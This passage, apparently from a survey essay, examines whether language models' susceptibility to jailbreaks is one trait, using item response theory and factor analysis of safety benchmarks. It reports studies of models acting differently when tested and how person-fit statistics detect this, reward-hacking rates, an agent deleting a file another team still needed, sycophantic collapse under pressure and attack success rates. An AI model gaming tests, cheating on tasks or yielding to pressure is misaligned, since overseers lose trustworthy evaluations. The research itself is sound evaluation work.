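If each attack is run only once on each model, the interaction includes chance variation, which makes the patchwork view look better than it should. Repeated runs can separate the interaction from chance. The choice of models also matters, because adding one old and very weak model to a group of similar ones will raise the share of variation attributed to the model.

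A subtler problem is that percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. Suppose an attack triples the odds of an override for every model. A model with an override rate of 5% will rise to 14%, and one with a rate of 50% will rise to 75%. The second increase is much larger in percentage points, so the analysis will show an interaction between model and attack, even though the effect on the odds was identical. Working with the logarithm of the odds avoids this, which is one reason to use the statistical models that psychologists developed for exams.

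### Estimating a hidden score

Item response theory treats each language model as a test-taker and each request as an exam question, or item. It assumes that the test-taker has a latent variable $\theta$, which nobody observes directly, and estimates it from the pattern of passes and failures. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of passing an item is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

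In safety tests, a pass usually means a safe response, so a high $\theta$ means low susceptibility. An item's difficulty $b$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a model passes the item half the time. Its discrimination $a$ is how sharply the item separates models above that point from those below it.

If an item has $b = 0$ and $a = 1.5$, a model with $\theta = 1$ passes it 82% of the time and a model with $\theta = -1$ passes it 18% of the time. If $a = 0.5$ instead, the rates are 62% and 38%, so a single response is much weaker evidence of which model gave it. The usual measure of an item's information is $a^2P(1-P)$. By this measure, the item with $a = 1.5$ gives as much information about a model with $\theta = 0$ as nine items with $a = 0.5$.

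On the trait view, a single $\theta$ for each model should predict its responses to items from very different attacks. On the patchwork view, a model would need a separate $\theta$ for each kind of attack, and fitting just one would give many items a low $a$.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to each of eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 language models. The values of $a$ varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and three factors described the results across the benchmarks better than one factor did. Most items were plain questions and requests, so these results are only indirect evidence about attacks.

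Even 192 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, since exams for people often have thousands of test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu point out that testing the same model again may reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. With few test-takers, some items seem to distinguish between models better than they do. To check for this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest $a$ in one half, and estimated $a$ for those items again in the other. On average, the items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. This rose to 76% when the researchers added assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

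An estimated $\theta$ can also look more precise than it is. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,000 hostile prompts on which 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The $\theta$ estimates for these 67 models range from 1.19 to 6.06, which looks like a large difference. But a model that passes 99.9% of 1,000 items has failed only one, so its exact position depends on very little evidence. Across the paper's six benchmarks, ranking models by $\theta$ gave almost the same order as ranking them by the percentage of safe responses, with correlations of at least 0.97.

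The method predicts the response to each item, so a researcher can check whether a model fails on the items where its overall score would lead one to expect failure. For the trait question, this check is more useful than a better ranking.

### Checking whether one score describes a model

Suppose four items have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with $a = 1.5$. One model passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones, while another does the reverse. Both pass half the items and get an estimated $\theta$ of 0. A model with that score has a 61% chance of producing the first pattern and about a 1 in 13,000 chance of producing the second. The score therefore describes the first model well but is misleading for the second.

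Person-fit statistics put a number on this. With $x_j$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $P_j$ for the predicted probability of a pass, the common statistic $l_z$ starts from the log-probability of the whole pattern and standardises it:

$$\ell = \sum_j \big[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big], \qquad l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\text{SD}(\ell)}$$

A very negative value means the pattern is much less likely than expected for a model with that score. In exams for people, such a value can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

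Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether $l_z$ could detect models that behave differently under test. They used system prompts that announced an evaluation and told the model to be as cautious as possible on every request, only in the category of harm where it was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 10% of 171 unaltered models, $l_z$ flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with caution on every request.

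Uniform caution is hard to detect this way because it produces the same pattern as a model that really is more cautious. Comparing the new $\theta$ with the model's earlier one caught 84% of those runs. There were only about 30 runs of each kind, and the researchers warn that a model trained to behave differently when tested might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

The same statistic could identify a model that is strong overall but has one unexpected weakness. It would be much less useful if the patchwork view were true of every model. Failures on different items would then be unrelated, so the fitted values of $a$ would be close to zero, hardly any pattern would count as surprising, and $l_z$ would look normal for every model. A good fit therefore supports the trait view only if the items also discriminate well between models.

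### Propensities with two limits

Unlike the two-parameter model, the two-sided model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues does not assume that more of $\theta$ is always better. One of their items offers \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 or a 1% chance of \$500. The second option is worth the most on average. A reckless language model may choose the third and an overcautious one the first, so success requires an aversion to risk between about −3 and 1 on their scale. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

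The limits come from GPT-4.1, which rated each question from its text using written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. Unlike the difficulties in ordinary item response theory, these ratings did not depend on how any model had answered. The researchers then set each model's $\theta$ to the value that made its actual answers most probable.

A test of the estimates used system prompts to push twelve models towards each of the seven levels. The correlation between the intended and measured levels was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. Exceptions included GPT-4o, which had a correlation of only 0.60 for introversion. We can't tell from the statistics alone whether such a model resists the instruction or follows it badly.

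They then tested whether information about propensities helps predict which questions a model will get right. They measured predictive performance by AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage provided, predictors that used only the abilities each question requires had an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding ratings for the tendency to answer without knowing raised AUROC by just under 0.02.

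A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, that were not designed to measure propensities. The extra ratings made no significant difference when the predictors had seen other questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks the predictors had not seen, adding the ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved it for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.0068). The gain is small, but it appears on unfamiliar tasks, where a stable propensity should help. It supports the question ratings more directly than any particular model's $\theta$, since the ratings were what the researchers added.

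Applying this to susceptibility would be difficult because researchers would have to describe each level in a way that fits persuasion, role-play and ciphers alike.

### Reliable scores without a single trait

A score is reliable if a second, similar test would put the models in much the same order. For a test of $k$ items whose average correlation with one another is $\bar{r}$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability as

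$$\rho = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

With 37 items and an average correlation of 0.10 between them, the total score's reliability is 3.7/4.6, or about 0.80, which many researchers would consider good. Yet at a correlation of 0.10, one item accounts for only 1% of the variation in another. The total is reliable because the variation specific to each item largely cancels out, while the little that the items share adds up.

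The items don't even need to measure the same weakness for reliability to be high. For example, suppose a test has 20 persuasion items and 20 cipher items. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.20, and items of different kinds don't correlate at all. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.097, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.81. The total score therefore looks like a good measure of one weakness, although the test measures two unrelated ones.

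Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a real case much like this. They averaged the scores from their eight benchmarks, although one rewards answering harmless requests that stricter models tend to refuse. The average correlation between benchmarks was only 0.10. Even so, 25 well-chosen items predicted the models' order on the combined score with a correlation of 0.79.

The formula also applies to whole attacks. The thirteen attacks that Xu and colleagues ran have an average correlation of about 0.51, which implies a reliability of 0.93 for a model's average over all thirteen. A buyer could trust that average somewhat as a summary of attacks like those, but it would have been a poor guide to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that model's results varied so much between attacks.

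Low reliability causes the opposite mistake, making two success rates look less correlated than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two rates' reliabilities. If both rates have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.56. Weak correlations between attacks may therefore mean that the weaknesses are separate, or only that each test was too short and noisy. Readers can correct for this if a study reports the reliability of each rate.

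### Whether such scores measure a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues argue that scores of this kind don't measure dispositions if researchers infer the scores from response patterns alone. A high $b$ means only that many models failed the item, and a low $\theta$ means only that a model failed items that others tended to pass. Explaining the failures by the item's difficulty would then be circular. Two items can also have the same $b$ for different reasons. A model might comply with one forbidden request because it's written in a cipher and with another because the user sounds desperate.

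They also object that the results depend on which models were tested. In a typical analysis, zero on the scale is roughly the average of the models in the study. If researchers add twenty very safe models, an older model's $\theta$ will fall, although the model itself has not changed.

The second objection has a partial answer. If the two-parameter model is correct, changing the test-takers alters only the zero point and units of the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Researchers can also, as Takayama and Shimizu mention, estimate the items once and score new models against those fixed values, so that adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. This works only if the items keep the same difficulty relative to one another, which is doubtful for attacks. Once a developer has trained its models against a particular kind of role-play, those items become easy for its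 models but stay hard for other developers' models.

The charge of circularity needs a different reply, much of which Voudouris and colleagues supply themselves. They say the fault lies in how researchers use item response theory, not in the method. Psychologists who study working memory, for instance, can use a theory of how memory works to predict which recall tasks will be harder before anyone takes the test. The theory gives the measurement its meaning, and the statistical model makes it more precise.

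Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same for AI by rating questions from their text. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, they extended the two-sided method to 28 propensities, with more than 8,000 questions. One language model wrote each question to fit a specified range of levels, and another rated it without seeing that range. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%, which is only moderate precision on a seven-level scale. This agreement shows that two language models read the questions in similar ways, but not that the ratings predict what a tested model will do. The battery includes conformity and agreeableness, which are perhaps the closest to susceptibility, but nothing on giving way to pressure to break guidelines.

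A score can be useful before anyone knows what causes it. If a model's $\theta$ from persuasion attempts predicted how it responds to ciphers, a tester could use that fact without a theory of either. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such scores are useful for comparison. Voudouris is also a senior author of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' paper, which describes its factor names as summaries of patterns and not necessarily validated constructs. But prediction alone wouldn't show whether the models share a disposition or whether some developers have patched more weaknesses than others.

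The linear logistic test model, an extension of item response theory that Voudouris and colleagues mention in a footnote, could help close this gap. It calculates an item's difficulty from features that researchers specify in advance. For overrides, these might be the urgency of the request, the strength of the justification and the amount of decoding required. Researchers could estimate how much each feature affects difficulty from one set of requests, then predict the difficulty of new ones. If the predictions were accurate, difficulty would be more than a restatement of the failure rate, and a model's $\theta$ would indicate how much pressure of a known kind it can withstand.

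## Whether models that fail one safety test fail others

If the trait view is right, a model that does badly on one safety test should tend to do badly on others. Three studies from 2026 looked for this pattern by comparing many models' results on many tests. Two found a single dominant common factor, while the third found that at least two factors were needed, and its analysis favored three. The tests mostly measured something broader than susceptibility to attack. Capability, shared developers and the choice of judge could also have produced some of the pattern.

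### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between every pair of tests and looks for a small number of latent variables that could have produced them. With a single factor, it describes model $i$'s score on test $j$, in standard deviations above or below the mean, as

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's position on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the result specific to that test, including chance. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the test and the factor. If this description is right, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for the first test and 25% for the last.

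Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Each sum, or component, has an eigenvalue, which is divided by the number of tests to give the component's share of the variance. One component always comes out largest, even in random data, so parallel analysis keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the corresponding component in random data of the same size.

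These methods can show that a test measures more than one weakness, even when its high reliability suggests that it measures only one. The invented test with 20 persuasion items and 20 unrelated cipher items had a reliability of 0.81, but its two largest components would be the same size, each accounting for 12% of the variance, so an analyst would see that it measured two things.

A dominant factor in test scores need not have a single cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the method to tests of models' abilities and distinguishes a statistical pattern in the scores from a claim about what produces it. Psychologists have long had the same argument about human intelligence. As an alternative to a single general ability, Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that any two tests correlate because they share some of them.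 Similarly, developers who fix many separate weaknesses could produce a common factor in safety test scores without any single property behind it.

### Results of the three studies

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, privacy and resistance to attack. Many scenarios are conversations in which the pressure increases step by step. In one, a user asks for harmless advice about passwords, then gradually moves towards asking how to get into someone else's account. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behaviour.

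About 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%, and parallel analysis kept just the first. Petrova and Burden argue that several indicators, including an internal consistency of 0.978, agree on one factor. But these indicators are nearly equivalent. With 37 tests, an average correlation of 0.54 is enough to produce a reliability of 0.98 under the Spearman-Brown formula, and it guarantees that the first component explains at least 55% of the variance. The case for one factor therefore rests mostly on the average correlation, which comes from only 24 models.

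Only self-preservation had a negative loading (−0.11). Supporting a kill switch gets top marks under its scoring guide, so the minus sign would mean that models that behave better elsewhere accept shutdown slightly less readily. Petrova and Burden suggest there is a real conflict between sticking to a goal and accepting interruption. But a correlation across 24 models has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours.

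The behaviours closest to overrides vary a good deal in how strongly they depend on the factor:

| Behaviour | Loading | Variance explained by the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting gradual escalation | 0.90 | 82% |
| Rejecting malicious system prompts | 0.87 | 76% |
| General robustness to attack | 0.80 | 64% |
| Refusing to produce harmful content | 0.66 | 44% |
| Resisting attacks that begin the model's answer for it | 0.49 | 24% |
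| Giving system instructions their proper priority | 0.43 | 18% |

Scores for refusing harmful content were nearly all high, which limits how strongly they can correlate with other scores. Scores on attacks that write the start of the model's answer ranged from 1.80 to 4.76, so a narrow range can't explain why a model's overall score predicted them poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66, but scored only 3.36 on these attacks. Similarly, Anthropic's models had a higher overall average than OpenAI's, but a lower one on the three robustness behaviours (3.92 versus 4.43).

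Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a different answer with their eight benchmarks. They used the two-parameter model to estimate a separate $\theta$ for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit the data poorly, with an error of 0.32 on a standard measure of fit, where researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%.

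They called the first of the three dimensions refusal strictness. It covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and, with the opposite sign, one that rewards answering harmless requests. The second, truthfulness, covers a test of common misconceptions and, more surprisingly, a benchmark of harmful requests called Do-Not-Answer. The third, contextual harm, covers a set of health questions and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. As a check, the researchers analysed 5,055 individual items without grouping them by benchmark. They again rejected a single dimension, but two dimensions did better than three on one of the two criteria.

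Although a one-factor model fitted badly, the 47% is comparable to results from human intelligence tests, where Krakauer notes that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. Many psychologists who accept a general factor of intelligence also place several broad abilities beneath it, and the tests of harmful requests might have a similar structure. The factors for refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65, and five harm benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.57, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54. Truthfulness did not fit this pattern, since its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.01.

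The last study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compared topics of harm. The researchers sent 16 models 315 requests about 18 kinds of harm, each in ten languages. They ran most models at several settings of randomness, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to each request. GPT-5.2 judged all 1.9 million responses. To treat the test as measuring one thing, the researchers had required the first eigenvalue to be 3 times the second, and it was 7.4 times the second. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline.

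A model that helps with theft also tends to help with weapons or fraud. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, although correlations between scores can't establish a mechanism. The finding is good evidence that a model's failures on different topics are related. But it concerns the subject of a request more than the form of an attack, so it leaves open whether a model that is vulnerable to persuasion is also vulnerable to requests written in cipher.

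The language of the request affected safety differently across models. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, but all 16 configurations of Grok failed most in English. On average, those configurations gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it failed to understand them, but such failures accounted for only about 2% of responses. Altogether, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English.

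On XSafety the number was again 22, out of 53, but eight of the Grok configurations were no longer in the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Even the direction of a model's language weakness therefore depended partly on the set of requests. The patchwork view predicts this kind of interaction, although there is also a large general difference between models.

### Why the answers differ

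The studies used very different tests. Truthfulness has no obvious connection with refusing harmful requests, so adding a truthfulness test naturally adds a factor. Petrova and Burden covered an even wider range of behaviour and still found one dominant factor, but they built all their scenarios with similar methods and in a similar form, and used the same judge to score them. These similarities can make tests correlate even when the behaviours are different.

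The choice of judge may affect the results more than the choice of test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark with the judge its creators had prescribed, and the three factors they found correspond to the kinds of judge. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as the judge, and both in the contextual harm factor use a search for telltale phrases. The remaining two use a trained classifier and a measure of similarity to reference answers. This could explain why Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, falls in the same factor as a test of misconceptions. Some of the separation between factors may therefore come from differences between the judges rather than between the models.

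Using a single judge creates the opposite risk, because any lasting bias towards one model raises all the correlations. Petrova and Burden checked whether their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, favoured its own family by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same conversations. All three judges rated Claude models higher than the others, by 0.34 to 0.39 points, so Claude Opus 4.5 was apparently not favouring its own family. But the judges could share a bias that this check wouldn't reveal, such as a preference for careful and well-organised answers.

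The 37 behaviours may look more alike than they are, because the judge may have scored each answer from a general impression. On 50 conversations, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, but when both marked which specific faults had occurred, their choices hardly overlapped (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). One could test this explanation by scoring half of the behaviours with one judge and half with another, then checking whether behaviours in different halves still correlate.

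Random noise also affects how large a factor appears. Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed in exactly one way. The first component explained 24% of the variance with one response to each request, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Noise may also have weakened the result on XSafety, where the researchers collected only one response to each request. Noise is less likely to explain the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, because each of their $\theta$ estimates combines at least 200 items, and random noise doesn't usually produce additional factors that pass parallel analysis.

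Most of these tests used plain requests. One exception among the eight benchmarks, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, tests whether a model stays safe when the style of a request changes. It loaded on the same factor as two sets of plain harmful requests, which is modest evidence that models that refuse plain requests also resist at least one kind of disguise. But Petrova and Burden's loadings show that other kinds of attack can behave differently.

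### Resistance or strictness

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Two of the harm benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. This is a problem for the trait view, because the harm benchmarks could share either resistance to override or only a general readiness to refuse.

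An over-refusal test can load on the same factor as the other tests even though it runs in the opposite direction, so it doesn't add a factor. It does change what the factor means. It also distorts the average correlation, which is −0.18 across the three benchmarks but 0.78 if the sign of OR-Bench-Hard is reversed.

Strictness explains only part of the correlation between the harm benchmarks. Holding the OR-Bench-Hard score constant lowers the correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench only from 0.89 to about 0.79. Among models equally willing to answer harmless requests, those that refuse more harmful requests on one benchmark generally refuse more on the other. But both benchmarks test harmful requests with little pressure to comply, so the remaining correlation may reflect how well models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones rather than how well they follow their guidelines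 under pressure.

Researchers studying attacks can similarly mistake a difference in how often models comply without an attack for a difference in susceptibility. Suppose that without an attack, a strict model complies with 1% of forbidden requests and a lenient one with 10%. If an attack multiplies the odds of compliance by ten for both, the strict model will comply with 9% and the lenient one with 53%. The lenient model will look far more susceptible under every such attack, and results across attacks will correlate strongly. Yet each attack has the same effect on both models' odds, and the whole difference comes from how often they comply without an attack.

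Whether this counts against the trait view depends on the purpose. The ranking is enough for a buyer who wants to know which model will abandon its guidelines more often, but a developer who wants to know whether pressure affects some models more than others needs each model's change from its baseline, preferably in log-odds. Each attack needs separate baseline runs, because subtracting the same noisy baseline from both attacks creates a spurious correlation between the two sets of results.

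Petrova and Burden's factor is probably less open to this objection, because their scoring guide reserves the top marks for answers that are both appropriate and helpful. A model that refused everything would lose marks. But they did not separately test harmless requests that look harmful, so they could not measure how much of the factor reflected strictness.

Newer indexes combine refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public tests of these behaviours with a fifth test of whether models still refuse under common attacks. A model can't reach the top by refusing everything. But a strict model and a lenient one can get the same total, so anyone interested in susceptibility needs the separate test results.

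### Capability

More capable models may do better on every safety test because they understand requests better. Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, for the 19 models it had scored. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

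They did not repeat the analysis with capability removed. By a rough calculation, if capability affected the behaviours only through the general factor, removing it would lower their average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36, so a smaller common factor would probably remain. Some individual results are also hard to explain by capability alone. For example, Mistral Large 3 had the lowest overall score of all 24 models, below the same company's Small 3.2.

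The other two factor analyses did not control for capability. This is a particular weakness in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' work, because their models range from about 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and very small models may misunderstand requests on every benchmark.

Attacks provide more direct evidence. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 29 others with four methods that imitate human attackers, including persuasion and gradual escalation. For each target, they took the highest success rate across all attackers and methods. This rate was lower for targets with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A fitted curve explained 83% of the variation between targets.

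That figure excludes four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their capability would predict. Later Llama models were not. The early models suggest that heavy safety training can make a weak model hard to override, so capability and susceptibility are at least partly separate. Panfilov and colleagues also found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. A target's capability may therefore predict little about how it would fare against a much stronger attacker.

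An explanation based on capability can be compatible with the view that susceptibility is a trait. If capable models resist many attacks because they are better at recognising what a user is really after, they have a general protective property that testers could use to make predictions, though it would reflect recognition more than willingness to comply. This explanation should work less well for ciphers, since a model has to be fairly capable to read one at all. If capability were the main cause of the correlations, ciphers should fit the common factor worse than persuasion does.

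Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population, because each is meant to improve on earlier ones. Early models do badly on every test and later ones do well, so scores on any two tests will correlate over a long enough period. In Krakauer's data on four ability tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. As Krakauer says, four models are far too few to confirm a decline. If the decline is real, it may be because developers are specialising in different skills, and a common factor in safety could weaken in the same way.

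### Developers and related models

Models from one developer share training data, methods and often a base model, so their scores are not independent in the way that different people's scores are. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in Petrova and Burden's overall scores, compared with an average of about 35% when the same scores are assigned to developers at random. The 24 models therefore provide much less evidence than 24 unrelated models would, perhaps closer to one data point for each of the nine developers.

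Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the correlations could come from developers applying similar training to many goals at once. Comparing each model only with others from the same developer would help test this. If a developer's more robust models also did better on the other tests, that would strengthen the case that the correlations reflect a property of individual models. This study's groups of three or four models are too small for that comparison.

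The 61 rows in Zhang and colleagues' data come from only 16 models, made by five developers and run at different randomness settings. The settings made little difference to a model's estimated $\theta$. Copying every row several times would leave the correlations almost unchanged but make them look much more certain. The researchers refitted their item response model using one configuration of each model, and the models' ranking barely changed. They did not repeat the factor analysis this way, although it is the analysis that bears on the trait view.

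Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied many more models, but 36 of the 192 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and another 19 come from Mistral. Some models from different companies are also related, such as Llama and the Hermes models that Nous Research trained from it. The researchers did not correct for related models, so if Qwen models share a profile of strengths and weaknesses, that profile will strongly influence the factors.

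Their data also show that two models can match on every summary score and still fail on different requests. Among the 8,911 possible pairs of models, 41 scored so similarly that a 40-item test could not tell the two models apart on any of the eight benchmarks. Yet the typical pair among these 41 received different verdicts on 1,052 of about 5,000 items. Some of these disagreements are due to chance, especially on the benchmark that scores similarity to reference answers, but every pair disagreed on at least 284 items. Of the 41 pairs, 17 consisted of models from different developers.

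### Comparing one attack with another

None of the three factor studies directly shows whether models that are weak to one type of attack are also weak to another. Their correlations are between behaviours, benchmarks or topics. Panfilov and colleagues used four attacks on each target, but their capability analysis uses only the highest success rate, so it doesn't show whether the same targets were weak to all four.

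The table of thirteen attacks and ten models from Xu and colleagues is therefore still the most direct evidence. The average correlation between attacks is 0.51, so the largest component explains at least 55% of the variance, close to the 60% in Petrova and Burden's study. This agreement gives some support to the trait view because the studies used different tests and judges. But with ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be clearly different from zero, so we can conclude little from individual pairs of attacks. The models also differ in age, capability and developer, and any of these could account for much of the average correlation.

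On present evidence, susceptibility to different attacks seems more likely to share a moderate common factor than to share none. Attacks that begin the model's answer load weakly on this factor, which suggests that it does not cover every type of attack.

### The spread between current models

Recent models still differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, publishes results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks, though not every model has results on every benchmark. In Gray Swan's public attack competition in November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

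The tracker also lets readers compare a few of the newest models across different tests. The first two columns below give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model engaged in reward hacking, meaning it cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
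|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column. The match between the first two columns is unsurprising because both tests use jailbreaks and differ mainly in topic. The match with the cheating test is more interesting because nobody presses the model to misbehave. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a model that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. Agreement between this test and the jailbreak tests would suggest a factor broader than susceptibility. However, two of the three models come from OpenAI, so the agreement could easily reflect a difference between two companies.

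Other results also suggest that the developer matters. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI compared how much it cost to reliably break four models' safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than \$300 each, but the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Safeguards can include filters outside the model, so this result may reflect the finished products more than the models' own dispositions.

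But a model's developer doesn't fully determine how often it cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large must come from something about the particular models, such as their size or how Google trained them.

Each cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and models with similar averages could rank very differently from one scenario to the next. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest average, must have cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest, in more than half of the scenarios. Astra's average of 0.8% means that its rates in the 25 scenarios add up to 20 percentage points, so it can't have cheated in more than 20% of runs in any of them. To average 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have exceeded 20% in at least 14.

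The same reasoning supports much weaker conclusions about models with similar averages. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time on average, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Either model could have reached that average by cheating every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them, so the two could be weak in entirely different scenarios.

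## Whether yielding to social pressure goes with breaking rules

Language models also yield to pressure when nobody is asking them to break a rule. A user can often get a model to retract a correct answer by insisting that it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user against the evidence. Conformity means following a group, as when a model drops its answer because several other speakers have agreed on a different one. If the same general tendency to yield underlies sycophancy, conformity and abandoning guidelines, a tester could learn something about how well a model keeps its rules by arguing with it about trivia.

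### How they differ

Sycophancy and conformity differ from an override in that the model abandons an answer rather than a rule. The other party's aims usually differ too. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its sycophancy test from jailbreaking because the simulated user is stubborn and mistaken but isn't trying to extract forbidden output. But if a model's guidelines require honesty, agreeing with a false claim under pressure is also an override, though usually a mild one.

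Giving way is sometimes right. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates informational influence, where a group's answers serve as evidence, from normative influence, which comes from social pressure. Five doctors disagreeing with a diagnosis is a good reason to reconsider it. Yet a model that never changed its answer, even when given good evidence, would get a perfect score on most sycophancy tests.

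Sycophancy may be several different behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that the word covers both deference to a user's claims and flattery of the user. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models abandon facts, and as the least sycophantic on one that tests how models validate people who ask for advice.

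### Evidence for a link

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, compared sycophancy and conformity in 15 models, using about 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested sycophancy by having a single authoritative user back a wrong answer, and conformity by having three agents agree on one. Models that gave way more often to the user also tended to do so with the group ($R^2$ = 0.31, a correlation of about 0.56).

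Zhang and Chen call this correlation strong, but with 15 models the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be very weak or very strong. Both conditions also used the same questions, so a model that knew the material poorly would probably yield more in both, regardless of how susceptible it is to authority or group pressure.

Tang and colleagues compared two kinds of sycophancy, one of which is closer to breaking a rule. A second language model played a user who either held a false belief or took a stereotype for granted, and who produced a new argument every turn. A model collapsed if it asserted the false belief or the stereotype as a general truth. These are the collapse rates within 25 turns for the four commercial models:

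| Model | False beliefs | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 21% |
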